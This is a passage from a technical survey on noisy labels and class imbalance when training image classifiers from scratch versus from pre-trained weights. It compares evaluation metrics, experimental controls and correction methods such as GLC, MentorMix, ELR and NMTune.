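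Sometimes the clean accuracies already nearly match, so no line is needed. On Stanford Cars with tuned dropout, Jiang and colleagues' network trained from scratch reached 92.4% with clean labels, and their pre-trained network reached 91.9%. With 60% symmetric corruption, the network trained from scratch peaked at 18.5% and the pre-trained network at 50.9%, a difference that better clean accuracy cannot explain.

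Pre-training also affects which clean test to use. When models learned from different data sources, *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) recommends a standard test for each source and replaces the fitted line with a plane. This matters most for a model such as CLIP when it classifies images without training on the target data. If both networks train on the same target images, clean accuracy on that task is the natural basis for comparison.

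### Peak, selected and final accuracy

Reporting peak rather than final accuracy can also reverse a result. The table uses the accuracies Jiang and colleagues published for plain training on Mini-ImageNet with clean labels and with 80% symmetric corruption.

| Starting weights | Peak: clean → 80% | Loss (points) | Final: clean → 80% | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.1% → 25.9% | 47.2 | 72.8% → 14.0% | 58.8 |
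| Pre-trained | 85.1% → 76.1% | 9.0 | 83.3% → 19.7% | 63.6 |

At the peak, the pre-trained network loses far less accuracy than the randomly initialised one. By the end of training, it loses slightly more, though it is still more accurate.

Papers should report both peak and final accuracy. Peak accuracy overstates the performance of a network that memorises wrong labels if training continues, because nobody can be sure of finding the peak without clean labels. Final accuracy shows what happens without a good stopping rule.

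Comparisons should also report the accuracy at the point where a practical rule would stop training. One such rule uses validation images whose labels are as unreliable as the training labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) gives a theoretical case for this and notes that many CIFAR-10 experiments used settings tuned on 10,000 clean images. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), stopping when accuracy on unreliably labelled validation data was highest gave an accuracy within a fraction of a percentage point of the true peak on two datasets.

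This can work because, by the formula for wrong test labels, symmetric errors shrink the differences between networks but keep their ranking. With ten classes and 60% wrong labels, a true difference of 3 points appears as 1 point. The errors also reduce precision. For a network with 77.5% true accuracy, 5,000 clean labels give a standard error of 0.6 points. With 60% of those labels wrong, the standard error rises to 2.0 points, so matching the precision of clean labels would take about 11 times as many images. The rule may fail if the errors follow a pattern that the network can learn, because a network that learns them also scores well on the validation labels.

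Holding out images also leaves fewer for training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) reports that holding out more images led to better choices of stopping point but left less accurate networks to choose from. It proposes tracking changes in the network's predictions on training images instead.

### Which measure for rare classes?

Macro accuracy is a sensible main measure for imbalanced data, but it can be the same for networks that fail in very different ways. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, trained small classifiers on frozen DINOv2 features to recognise eight kinds of skin lesion. They switched 40% of the training labels to similar-looking classes and tested several correction methods, including ELR and Co-Teaching.

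| Training method | Macro accuracy | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 53.6% | 39.4% | 71.6% |
| ELR | 53.3% | 13.0% | 85.8% |
| Co-Teaching | 35.1% | 0.0% | 83.9% |

Cross-entropy and ELR are tied on macro accuracy, but ELR misses 87% of the images in its worst class. That class is the fourth largest of the eight, so a separate average for the rarest classes would not reveal the problem. Co-Teaching had an overall accuracy of 68.1% but did not correctly classify any images from the three rarest classes.

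Accuracy for a single class can be very imprecise. If a network gets 12 of a class's 20 test images right, its measured accuracy is 60%, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval, which Taori and colleagues also use, runs from 36% to 81%. Even a score of zero out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of 16%. With 60 correct out of 100, the interval is 50% to 70%. Retraining the network with other random seeds does not solve this, because every run is scored on the same test images.

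The effect on each measure is different:

- **Macro accuracy** gives the rare class full weight despite its imprecision. Suppose nine classes have 1,000 test images each, a tenth has 20, and the true accuracy is 60% in all ten. The tenth class causes 85% of the sampling variance in macro accuracy.
- **Accuracy by class-size group** is steadier. Fifty rare classes with 20 test images each give 1,000 images in total and a standard error of about 1.5 points. But the average can hide a class that the network never recognises, and the boundaries between groups are arbitrary.
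- **Worst-class accuracy** reveals such failures but tends to exaggerate them, because the lowest of several imprecise scores is usually too low. If ten classes all have a true accuracy of 60% and 20 test images each, the worst will score about 43% on average.
- **Macro F1** also counts false alarms. The F1 score of a class is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of its images found, FN the number missed, and FP the number of other images wrongly given its label.

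F1 depends on how common each class is in the test set. Suppose a network finds 12 of 20 rare images and gives the rare label to 1% of the other images. With 1,000 other images, there are 10 false alarms and F1 is 57%. With 5,000 other images, there are 50 false alarms and F1 falls to 29%, although the network has not changed. F1 is therefore appropriate when false alarms matter and the test set has realistic class proportions. F1 scores from test sets with different class proportions should not be compared.

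No single measure is enough, so benchmarks can report several. *CLIMB* (2025), a benchmark of 73 imbalanced tabular datasets, reports macro F1, macro accuracy and the area under the precision-recall curve. On these datasets, discarding examples of common classes clearly lowered F1 and the area under the curve, even when the imbalance was mild.

The validation set needs the same care. *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) set aside a balanced validation set before making the CIFAR training data imbalanced. For CIFAR-100, this set had five images per class, or 500 in total, so the standard error at 50% accuracy is 2.2 percentage points. In practice, if a class had only five images, using them all for validation would leave none for training.

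### Which conditions should be equal?

A comparison isolates the effect of the starting weights only if everything else is equal or equally well chosen. Much recent work on long-tailed data does not attempt this. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* treats training from scratch and fine-tuning CLIP as separate settings, each with its own competing methods. Peng and colleagues list both kinds in one iNaturalist table, but the networks listed as trained from scratch are ResNet-50s, not randomly initialised copies of CLIP's image network. Chen and Su also compared different architectures.

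The learning rate alone can create an apparent difference in robustness. Saif and colleagues compared DINOv3 weights from satellite images with DINOv3 weights from web images. When each network used the learning rate chosen for it on clean labels, the satellite version lost 4.3 points more than the web version on the burn-scar maps. At a common learning rate, the difference was −0.2 points. A common rate can also be unfair, because it may suit one set of weights better. The safest approach is to search the same number of settings for each starting point at each corruption rate.

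*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) comes close to this but does not vary label corruption. The researchers ran the same grid of settings with random and ImageNet weights on seven datasets. Pre-trained networks generally performed better overall but were not consistently better at closing the gap between groups of people.

Accuracy may also fall because there are fewer usable images. Saif and colleagues also trained every network on a random 25% of the images with clean labels, which allows a partial check. The table gives the points lost compared with training on all the images with clean labels.

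| Dataset | Starting weights | Loss from label errors | Loss from using 25% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | Random | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Burn scars | DINOv3, satellite images | 18.1 | 8.7 |
| Burn scars | DINOv3, web images | 13.8 | 4.3 |
| French land cover | Random | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| French land cover | DINOv3, satellite images | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| French land cover | DINOv3, web images | 3.5 | 4.2 |

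On burn scars, label errors lowered the pre-trained networks' performance at least twice as much as losing three-quarters of the images did, so the errors must do harm beyond reducing the number of usable images. On French land cover, having fewer images hurt every network more than label errors did. An exact control would remove only the wrongly labelled images.

Real and artificial label errors should be compared at equal amounts of error, or one kind may seem more harmful only because there is more of it. Saif and colleagues trained networks on the Chesapeake dataset of aerial images. Using a coarse national land-cover map as labels lowered performance by 21.4 points, compared with 12.1 points for artificially coarsened labels. But the national map also agreed less well with the correct labels, and adjusting for that reduced the difference to 0.2 points.

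Failing to find a difference does not show that two networks are equally robust. Saif and colleagues call two networks equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 3 points of zero. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond that margin, they call the result undetermined. The margin is generous, since the average loss on French land cover was only 4.7 points. The two DINOv3 versions were equivalent on eight of nine datasets under the 3-point margin, but on four when the margin was 20% of the average loss.

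The three studies below include both random and pre-trained weights, but none meets every condition.

| Condition | Jiang and colleagues | Szczecina and colleagues | Saif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schedule tuned for each start | On clean labels only | No | Learning rate only |
| Control for fewer images | No | No | Partial |
| No overlap with pre-training data | Mostly for Cars, not for Mini-ImageNet | For SimCLR, not for ImageNet weights | Uncertain |
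| Real errors with random weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeated runs | Best run only | Five | Five |

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of label errors (symmetric, image-dependent and real) on seven medical datasets, but it compares ten correction methods, not starting weights. Its image-dependent errors come from a classifier trained on the test images, so some information from the test set may reach the training labels.

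### A fair test

CIFAR-10 would be a practical place to meet all these conditions. Its test set has 1,000 images per class, enough to measure an accuracy of 60% to within about 3 points. One architecture would start from random weights, from SimCLR pre-training on the training images, and from ImageNet weights. The ImageNet pre-training would use 32-by-32-pixel images and leave out related classes and near-duplicates of CIFAR images. Each starting point would then train on these sets:

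- all 50,000 images with correct labels
- a long-tailed set with an imbalance ratio of 100, which has 12,406 images
- a balanced set of the same size, with about 1,240 images per class
- all the images with the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected, at error rates of about 18% and 40%
- the same images with artificial errors that have the same corruption matrix as the human ones
- only the images that the human workers labelled correctly, at each of the two rates.

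SimCLR would use only the images in each set, so that it gets no extra examples of rare classes. The effect of imbalance itself is then

(gain from pre-training on the long-tailed set) − (gain on the balanced set of equal size)

The effect of the wrong labels is pre-training's gain on all the images minus its gain on the correctly labelled images alone. Both sets should have the same balance between classes. Comparing human with artificial errors shows whether it matters that human errors depend on the image.

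Every starting point would get the same number of trial settings on every set, including schedules long enough for random weights to catch up. The researchers would choose among these settings using validation labels of the same quality as the training labels, and report peak, selected and final accuracy. In each run, all three starting points would train on the same wrong labels. Ten runs per starting point would be a reasonable minimum, but more would be needed where results vary widely. If results varied as much as they did with ImageNet weights at 80% corruption, measuring a difference to within 3 points would take about 24 runs per starting point.

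The comparison would take a manageable amount of computing time. Ten trial settings and ten final runs for each of three starting points on each of nine training sets make 540 runs. Szczecina and colleagues needed about two hours for 100 epochs on CIFAR, so the total would be about 1,100 hours on one processor, plus pre-training and any longer schedules. Their own study took about 4,000 hours.

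## Do methods built for bad data still help a pre-trained network?

Correction and re-balancing methods could lose their value after pre-training if pre-training fixes the same problem. They could also become more useful, because many rely on a network's own predictions to find wrong labels, and a pre-trained network usually predicts better. Published results include examples of both.

### Correcting the loss with a corruption matrix

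Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, developed a method called Forward correction, which needs no clean labels. It has three steps:

1. Train a network on the corrupted labels in the usual way.
2. For each class i, find an image that this network assigns to the class with very high confidence, and assume that it truly belongs there. The network's probabilities for that image become row i of the estimated corruption matrix C.
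3. Train the final network, but multiply its predictions by C before comparing them with the recorded labels.

If the recorded label is j and the network gives true class i a probability of pᵢ, the corrected loss is

loss = −ln(C₁ⱼp₁ + C₂ⱼp₂ + … + C_Kj p_K)

With ten classes and 60% symmetric corruption, a network that is certain a picture shows a cat has a corrected prediction of 0.4 for the recorded label "cat" and 0.067 for each other label. Its average loss on cats is 1.99, the lowest it can reach without memorising. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the same certainty would produce a large loss on every wrong label. Memorising still lowers the corrected loss, which falls to −ln 0.4, or 0.92, if the network fits every recorded label.

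Patrini and colleagues proved that, with the true matrix and unlimited data, training with the corrected loss gives the same classifier as training on clean labels. The difficulty is estimating the matrix. With 60% pair corruption on CIFAR-100, a randomly initialised ResNet reached 17.1% accuracy without correction, 68.4% with the true matrix and 15.9% with the estimated one.

*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) introduces Gold Loss Correction (GLC), which improves the estimate with a small set of images whose labels are known to be right. Row i of the matrix is the first network's average prediction over the trusted images of class i. The final network trains on the trusted images with the ordinary loss and on the rest with the corrected loss. For pair corruption on CIFAR-100, GLC with 5% of the images trusted lowered the area under the error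 curve from 62.1 to 27.1, while Forward lowered it only to 61.6.

### Forward and GLC after pre-training

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues combined both methods with ImageNet pre-training. The table gives areas under the error curve, where lower is better.

| Dataset and starting weights | No correction | Forward | GLC, 5% trusted | GLC, 10% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
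| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 15.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained | 39.1 | 42.8 | 33.7 | 28.4 |

Forward helped networks trained from scratch a little, but after pre-training it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and made results worse on CIFAR-100. GLC helped about as much, in relative terms, after pre-training as from scratch. With 5% trusted data, it reduced the area under the CIFAR-10 error curve by 51% from scratch and 55% after pre-training. The reductions on CIFAR-100 were 16% and 14%.

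The harm from Forward may come from a higher learning rate rather than the correction itself. The pre-trained networks used a learning rate of 0.001 without correction and 0.01 with it, because the corrections made training less stable. The higher rate also lets a network memorise faster. Without a run that combines this rate with the ordinary loss, we cannot separate the two effects. GLC helped despite the higher rate, so the table may understate its benefit.

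Forward's results on networks trained from scratch are also uncertain. In the 2018 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, Forward reduced the area for the same type of network on CIFAR-10 from 31.9 to 9.1, a gain of 22.8 points compared with 3.2 in 2019. In the 2018 training set, 5% of the images had guaranteed correct labels, and training lasted 75 epochs instead of 100, but neither difference seems big enough to explain the gap. An area of 9.1 would beat the 15.9 of pre-training alone, so the 2019 finding that pre-training outperforms Forward on CIFAR-10 may depend on the set-up.

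GLC has an advantage of a different kind, which is the clean labels themselves. A pre-trained network might do well by training on those alone. Patrini and colleagues tested something close to this on Clothing1M, with a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights:

| Training data | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million shop labels | Ordinary | 68.9% |
| 1 million shop labels | Forward | 69.8% |
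| 50,000 clean labels | Ordinary | 75.2% |
| Shop labels, then clean labels | Forward, then ordinary | 80.4% |

Forward added only 0.9 points, even though the team used clean labels to estimate its matrix. Training on fifty thousand clean labels gave higher accuracy than training on a million unreliable shop labels, and using both gave higher accuracy still. The team did not try training with the ordinary loss on the shop labels and then on the clean ones, so we don't know how much Forward contributed to the final 80.4%.

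### Choosing and blending examples

MentorMix, which Jiang and colleagues introduced alongside their web-error datasets, does not estimate a matrix. It treats a high loss as a sign that a label may be wrong, and combines this with Mixup, an older method that trains on blends of two images and their labels:

blended image = λ × image A + (1 − λ) × image B

blended label = λ × label A + (1 − λ) × label B

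For each batch, the program sets a threshold at a chosen percentile of recent losses. It then draws a partner to blend with each image, and low-loss images are 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as high-loss ones. An image gets the larger share of its blend if its loss is below the threshold and the smaller share if its loss is above it. For example, a high-loss image labelled "dog" might make up 20% of a blend with a low-loss image labelled "cat", and the "dog" label would also count for 20%.

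The table gives peak accuracy averaged over ten corruption rates, and the share of the remaining errors that MentorMix removed.

| Dataset | Type of error | From scratch, plain → MentorMix | Errors removed | Pre-trained, plain → MentorMix | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | Symmetric | 58.3% → 70.9% | 30% | 82.3% → 84.2% | 11% |
| Mini-ImageNet | Web search | 64.9% → 67.0% | 6% | 81.6% → 83.3% | 9% |
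| Stanford Cars | Symmetric | 53.8% → 67.7% | 30% | 70.0% → 78.2% | 27% |
| Stanford Cars | Web search | 77.7% → 83.6% | 26% | 82.4% → 86.9% | 26% |

On Mini-ImageNet with symmetric errors, MentorMix added 12.6 points for the randomly initialised network but only 1.9 for the pre-trained one. This difference may overstate how redundant pre-training makes MentorMix, because the pre-trained network had probably already seen many of those images with correct labels. On Cars, where this overlap is much smaller, MentorMix removed about the same share of errors from both networks.

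Peak accuracy also understates how much the method helps. On Mini-ImageNet with symmetric errors, the published accuracies for networks trained from scratch average 69.2% with MentorMix and 49.7% without it at the end of training, a gain of 19.5 points. For pre-trained networks, the averages are 81.3% and 63.2%, a gain of 18.1 points. A pre-trained network therefore still needs protection from memorising wrong labels if nobody knows when to stop training.

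Some of MentorMix's lead may come from tuning. Jiang and colleagues tried up to nine combinations of its settings at each corruption rate and reported the best result on the test images. They did not run a comparable search at each rate for plain training.

Pre-training also changed which method was better. With symmetric errors on Cars, Mixup trained from scratch beat MentorNet, a method that gives less weight to high-loss examples, by 64.2% to 56.8%. After pre-training, MentorNet was ahead by 75.9% to 73.1%. With web errors, tuned dropout was slightly better than MentorMix from scratch but 3.1 points worse after pre-training. S-model, which learns a corruption matrix as an extra layer, changed the average by at most 0.4 points, whether training started from scratch or from a pre-trained network.

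### Combinations that add up

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) also uses the loss to find wrong labels. It fits two overlapping distributions to the losses, keeps the labels of the low-loss images and treats the other images as unlabelled. Two networks train together, each using the other's division of the data, which makes them less likely to reinforce their own mistakes.

DivideMix must first train briefly on all the labels, and *Combining Self-Supervised and Supervised Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) points out that this warm-up can easily overfit when most labels are wrong. Contrastive pre-training uses no labels, so it gives the warm-up a safer start. According to *CoDiM* (2021), Zheltonozhskii and colleagues used this pre-training to initialise DivideMix and ELR+, a variant of ELR. Xue and colleagues say the combination brought a large improvement.

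ELR keeps a running average of the network's earlier predictions for each image and rewards new predictions that are close to that average. This preserves what the network learned before it began to memorise wrong labels. Xue and colleagues tested ELR with and without SimCLR pre-training on 50 classes of WebVision, a collection of web images with natural label errors.

| Data | ELR, from scratch | SimCLR, no correction | SimCLR and ELR |
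|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 69.5% | 72.0% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 23.4% | 36.7% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 86.6% | 83.5% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 59.7% | 52.4% | 63.6% |
| WebVision, 50 classes | 76.3% | 71.8% | 79.5% |

Combining pre-training with ELR beat either method alone in four of the five rows. ELR helped pre-trained networks most where the errors had a pattern, adding 11.2 points on CIFAR-100 with class-dependent errors and 7.7 on WebVision. Pre-training alone protects least against these errors, so the two methods seem to complement each other.

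With 80% symmetric label errors on CIFAR-100, ELR, Mixup and a third method, Crust, did not improve on pre-training alone. This may be partly because the network was small. When Xue and colleagues replaced the ResNet-32 with a ResNet-34, which has 46 times as many weights, accuracy with SimCLR and Mixup rose from 30.3% to 69.4%. They did not report results for the larger network without Mixup.

Ghosh and Lan tested two other methods. One replaces cross-entropy with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the recorded label. This loss can never exceed 1/q, so a wrong label has less influence. The other, MWNet, uses 1,000 clean images to learn how much weight to give an example with a particular loss. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies with 81% of labels wrong:

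| Starting weights | Cross-entropy | Bounded loss | MWNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.7% | – | 25.8% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.9% | 90.9% |
| SimCLR | 82.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% |

When training started from random weights, MWNet did worse than plain training, though the two results come from different architectures. After ImageNet pre-training, it added 28 points. Researchers who tested it only from scratch would have rejected a method that works very well on a pre-trained network. MWNet added only 7 points to a SimCLR-pre-trained network, which already copes better with wrong labels.

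MWNet's gain probably comes partly from something in its training other than how it handles wrong labels. Starting from ImageNet weights, it reached 97.3% at a stated corruption rate of 20%, higher than the 96.5% that cross-entropy reached with clean labels.

On Clothing1M, replacing cross-entropy with bounded losses after SimCLR pre-training raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Researchers had already tried many correction methods on this dataset with ImageNet weights, and the best that Ghosh and Lan list reached 74.8%, compared with 73.3% for SimCLR with cross-entropy.

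### Re-balancing after pre-training

Hendrycks and colleagues compared pre-training with three re-balancing methods: oversampling, SMOTE and cost-sensitive loss. In the example of 1,000 cats, 100 dogs and 10 trucks, oversampling shows the network each truck image 100 times. SMOTE creates new truck images at points on the line between two similar ones. A cost-sensitive loss weights each image by the inverse of its class size, so a truck counts 100 times as much as a cat.

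Oversampling and cost-sensitive loss give each class the same total influence, but in the 2019 experiment oversampling lowered the CIFAR-10 error by 0.5 to 2.7 points, while the cost-sensitive loss never lowered it by more than 1.1. The extra training steps that come with repeated images may explain the difference. Pre-training beat all three methods, but the team used them only on networks trained from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have improved a pre-trained network.

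Logit adjustment changes the class scores. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives it from Bayes' rule. A network trained on imbalanced data estimates probabilities proportional to

P(image given class y) × π_y

where π_y is the class's share of the training data. Dividing by π_y leaves the part that does not depend on how common the class is. In terms of scores, which are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, the program picks the class with the highest

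score_y − τ ln π_y

where τ controls the strength and is normally 1. Suppose a network gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat, 5% a dog and 5% a truck. Dividing by the class shares and rescaling gives 14%, 8% and 78%, so the answer changes to "truck".

The loss that Shi and colleagues used with CLIP builds the same correction into training:

loss = −ln [exp(score_y + τ ln π_y) / Σ_c exp(score_c + τ ln π_c)]

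*Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) presents the two forms as alternatives.

The balanced loss that Chen and Su used on medical images is also logit adjustment. The table shows the change in percentage points when it replaced cross-entropy, both in training from scratch and in fine-tuning CLIP.

| Dataset | From scratch, overall / macro | CLIP, overall / macro |
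|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | −1.3 / +1.1 | −0.6 / +0.9 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | −8.8 / +7.8 | −8.8 / +10.2 |
| Chest X-rays (NIH-Chest) | −18.8 / +11.0 | −20.0 / +9.7 |

The changes are similar in both columns, although the architectures differ. We would expect this if pre-training improves the features but leaves the bias towards common classes in place. Logit adjustment still lowers overall accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if rare classes deserve more weight than their share of the data.

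Other re-balancing methods did worse. On ISIC, three of the five that Chen and Su tried on networks trained from scratch lowered macro accuracy by at least 3 points compared with cross-entropy. They did not test those three with CLIP.

### Methods designed for fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels*, Ahn, Ko and colleagues (2023) first examined how wrong labels affect pre-trained features. They fine-tuned four networks, including CLIP's image network, for five epochs on CIFAR-100. With 10% of the labels flipped, images of the same class moved closer together in feature space, but with 90% flipped, the classes became mixed.

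Their method, TURN, therefore keeps the feature extractor frozen until it has removed suspicious labels, and at first trains only the head, using the same bounded loss as Ghosh and Lan. It then separates low-loss from high-loss images within each class, fine-tunes the whole network on the low-loss ones, and repeats the selection every epoch. Ahn and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier correction methods with less computation. One strong earlier method, UNICON, took 676 minutes to train on CIFAR-100 from scratch, compared with 109 for plain training.

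TURN could be a poor choice for long-tailed data. It keeps the same number of images from every class, so a class with only ten usable images would limit all the others to ten. It also selects images with low loss, but an image can have a high loss because its class is rare, not because its label is wrong. Co-Teaching also selects low-loss images, and it missed the three rarest skin conditions in Li and Wang's experiment.

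Chen and Su's own method, SciLT, addresses rare classes. It blends the features of CLIP's last two layers, with each contributing at least a quarter, and trains one head on the blend with logit adjustment. It trains a second head on the last layer's features with ordinary cross-entropy, then combines the two heads' predictions. This recovers some of the overall accuracy lost to logit adjustment.

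Work on fine-tuning with wrong labels has also spread beyond images. *Towards Robust Adaptation of Graph Foundation Models under Label Noise* (2026), for example, concerns networks for data made up of linked items.

### Should researchers test methods on pre-trained networks?

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that correction methods should be tested on pre-trained networks, since otherwise the field may develop methods that are not the best in practice. Their evidence was thin because it came largely from one method, Forward, and a comparison with unequal learning rates. Later results support their conclusion better. When pre-training replaced random initialisation, Mixup and MentorNet swapped ranks on Stanford Cars, and MWNet went from useless to excellent on CIFAR-10. Anyone who plans to fine-tune a network should choose a correction method by testing it on a fine-tuned network.

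Methods for bad data still need testing on networks trained from scratch, because a suitable pre-trained network does not always exist. On chest X-rays, a small randomly initialised network did better than CLIP. *Combining Self-Supervised and Supervised Learning with Noisy Labels* reports that ImageNet features were not good enough to train a classifier that separates right from wrong labels when the target images differed too much from ImageNet's.

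Starting from random weights also keeps outside information out of the experiment. If the pre-training data contain the target images with their correct labels, as they probably did for Mini-ImageNet, even a good correction method can add little and will look weak. Self-supervised pre-training on the target images avoids that leak, but it does not completely isolate the method's effect, because the measured gain still depends heavily on which pre-training is used. MWNet gained 28 points with ImageNet weights and 7 with SimCLR.

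The most informative design is to train four networks, starting from either random or pre-trained weights, with and without the correction method, and to tune all four equally. Reporting the share of errors removed as well as the gain in percentage points would help to distinguish a method that has stopped working from one that has fewer errors left to remove.

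## What if the pre-training data are themselves mislabelled or imbalanced?

Pre-training datasets have faults of their own. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 5.8% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, and its training labels probably contain similar errors. Web collections are usually checked less carefully. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched the captions of several image-text datasets for ImageNet's class names and found that all the datasets were extremely imbalanced, mostly in favour of the same classes. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) uses the term "catastrophic inheritance" for harm that passes from flawed pre-training data, through the weights, to later tasks.

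### Wrong labels during pre-training

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) pre-trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet after randomly changing 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. They did the same with CLIP-style training on YFCC15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, by swapping captions between images. They then froze the features and trained a new head for each target task.

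For 14 target datasets, including CIFAR-10, Stanford Cars and the EuroSAT satellite images, the head's training and test images came from the same source. Networks pre-trained with 5% or 10% wrong labels did slightly better on these than networks pre-trained on the original labels. Higher corruption rates made them worse. In other tests, the head's training and test images came from different sources. For example, a head trained on photographs had to classify sketches, paintings and clip art of the same objects. In these tests, accuracy fell with only 5% wrong labels in the pre-training data and kept falling as the rate rose.

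Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, found the same pattern with a vision transformer and with 27 million captioned images. The effect shrank as more of the weights could change, from training only the head, to LoRA, to full fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, it was no longer prominent in ResNet-50, but the vision transformer still showed a significant gap.

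The benefit of slight corruption is less certain than the harm. The team tested the same few pre-trained networks on all 14 datasets and describes repeating only the training on target data, so one lucky pre-training run could improve all 14 results. But luck is a less likely explanation because the benefit appeared with both architectures and both kinds of pre-training.

### Which tests reveal the damage?

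The 2024 paper also gives COCO detection scores and accuracy on ImageNet itself. Both detectors in the table, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, started from the ResNet-50 weights.

| Wrong labels in pre-training | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | COCO AP, Faster R-CNN | COCO AP, RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 78.7% | 38.5 | 38.3 |
| 5% | 79.2% | 78.1% | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| 10% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 38.6 | 38.4 |
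| 20% | 76.3% | 74.7% | 38.4 | 37.9 |
| 30% | 73.1% | 68.1% | 37.9 | 37.0 |

ImageNet accuracy fell as soon as the researchers added wrong labels, but COCO scores barely changed until 20% of the labels were wrong. This may be because networks that start from random weights can match pre-trained ones when trained on all of COCO's training images, as Kaiming He and colleagues found, so faults in the pre-trained weights have little effect on the final score.

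ImageNet accuracy revealed the damage because the researchers left the validation labels unchanged and had an otherwise identical network, pre-trained on the original labels, for comparison. Someone who downloads a foundation model usually has neither. They are more likely to train and test on their own data from a single source, and slight corruption looked harmless or even useful in that kind of test. Testing on images from another source, such as a different camera or hospital, gives a better chance of finding the problem.

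*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in language models. Random noise in the text raised the loss by much less than its share of the data, yet could still harm performance on later tasks. Filtering never removes all the noise, but *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) reports that a short stage of training on artificial sequences before pre-training makes a model more tolerant of what remains.

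### What happens to the features

To see what wrong labels had changed, Chen and colleagues split each network's features into directions, as Xue and colleagues had done, and compared their strengths. If σᵢ is the singular value of direction i and pᵢ is its share of the total, their two measures are

singular value entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

largest singular value ratio = −ln p₁

The entropy is high when many directions have similar strength. The ratio, despite its name, rises when the strongest direction becomes less dominant. For example, four directions with strengths 7, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.94 and a ratio of 0.36. With strengths 4, 2, 2 and 2, the entropy is 1.33 and the ratio is 0.92.

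Both measures rose with the corruption rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that a little noise makes a network spread its features over more directions, which a new head can then use, while more noise fills those directions with memorised errors. They attribute the losses on new sources to the weakening of the strongest direction, which they believe transfers best. Their evidence is a correlation across networks and tasks. In Xue and colleagues' theory, having only a few strong directions also protects a network against wrong target labels, so corrupted pre-training might weaken that protection.

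Their repair, NMTune, leaves the pre-trained network frozen and adds two small trainable layers between it and the head. The loss is

cross-entropy + 0.01 × (change + overlap − p₁)

"Change" measures how far the new features differ from the old ones, and "overlap" measures how much different features repeat the same information. Subtracting p₁ rewards a stronger leading direction. The table shows published accuracies averaged over five large vision models, all pre-trained on real data with an unknown share of errors.

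| Method | Same source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.4% | 53.9% |
| Extra layers, no penalties | 82.5% | 55.4% |
| Extra layers with penalties (NMTune) | 83.7% | 56.5% |

More than half of the gain on new sources came from the extra layers alone. The penalties added about a point on both kinds of test, but they might help any network, so this does not show that they undo damage from wrong labels. The experiment with known corruption rates is more informative. With NMTune, the network pre-trained on the original labels became the best on same-source tests, so whatever benefit 5% corruption had given could also be obtained without corrupting the labels.

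According to *Stabilizing Feature Geometry in Noisy Pretrained Models for Robust Downstream Tasks* (2026), noise changes the directions as well as their strengths, so strengthening the existing directions addresses only part of the problem. In *From Pretraining to Pathology* (2025), Sun, Han and colleagues corrupted up to 30% of ImageNet's labels and tested the resulting features on tissue slides, skin lesions and chest X-rays. As corruption rose, the feature values became less skewed and fewer of them were extreme. The researchers propose two penalties that restore the skew and the extreme values during fine-tuning.

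### Long-tailed pre-training data

Self-supervised pre-training cannot absorb wrong labels, but its images can still include thousands of cats and only a few trucks. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters. Let A(n, r) be accuracy after pre-training on n images, where the smallest class is r times the size of the largest. Their measure is

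relative gap = [A(n, 1) − A(n, r)] / A(n, 1)

Both pre-training sets have n images, so the gap isolates the effect of imbalance from that of having less data.

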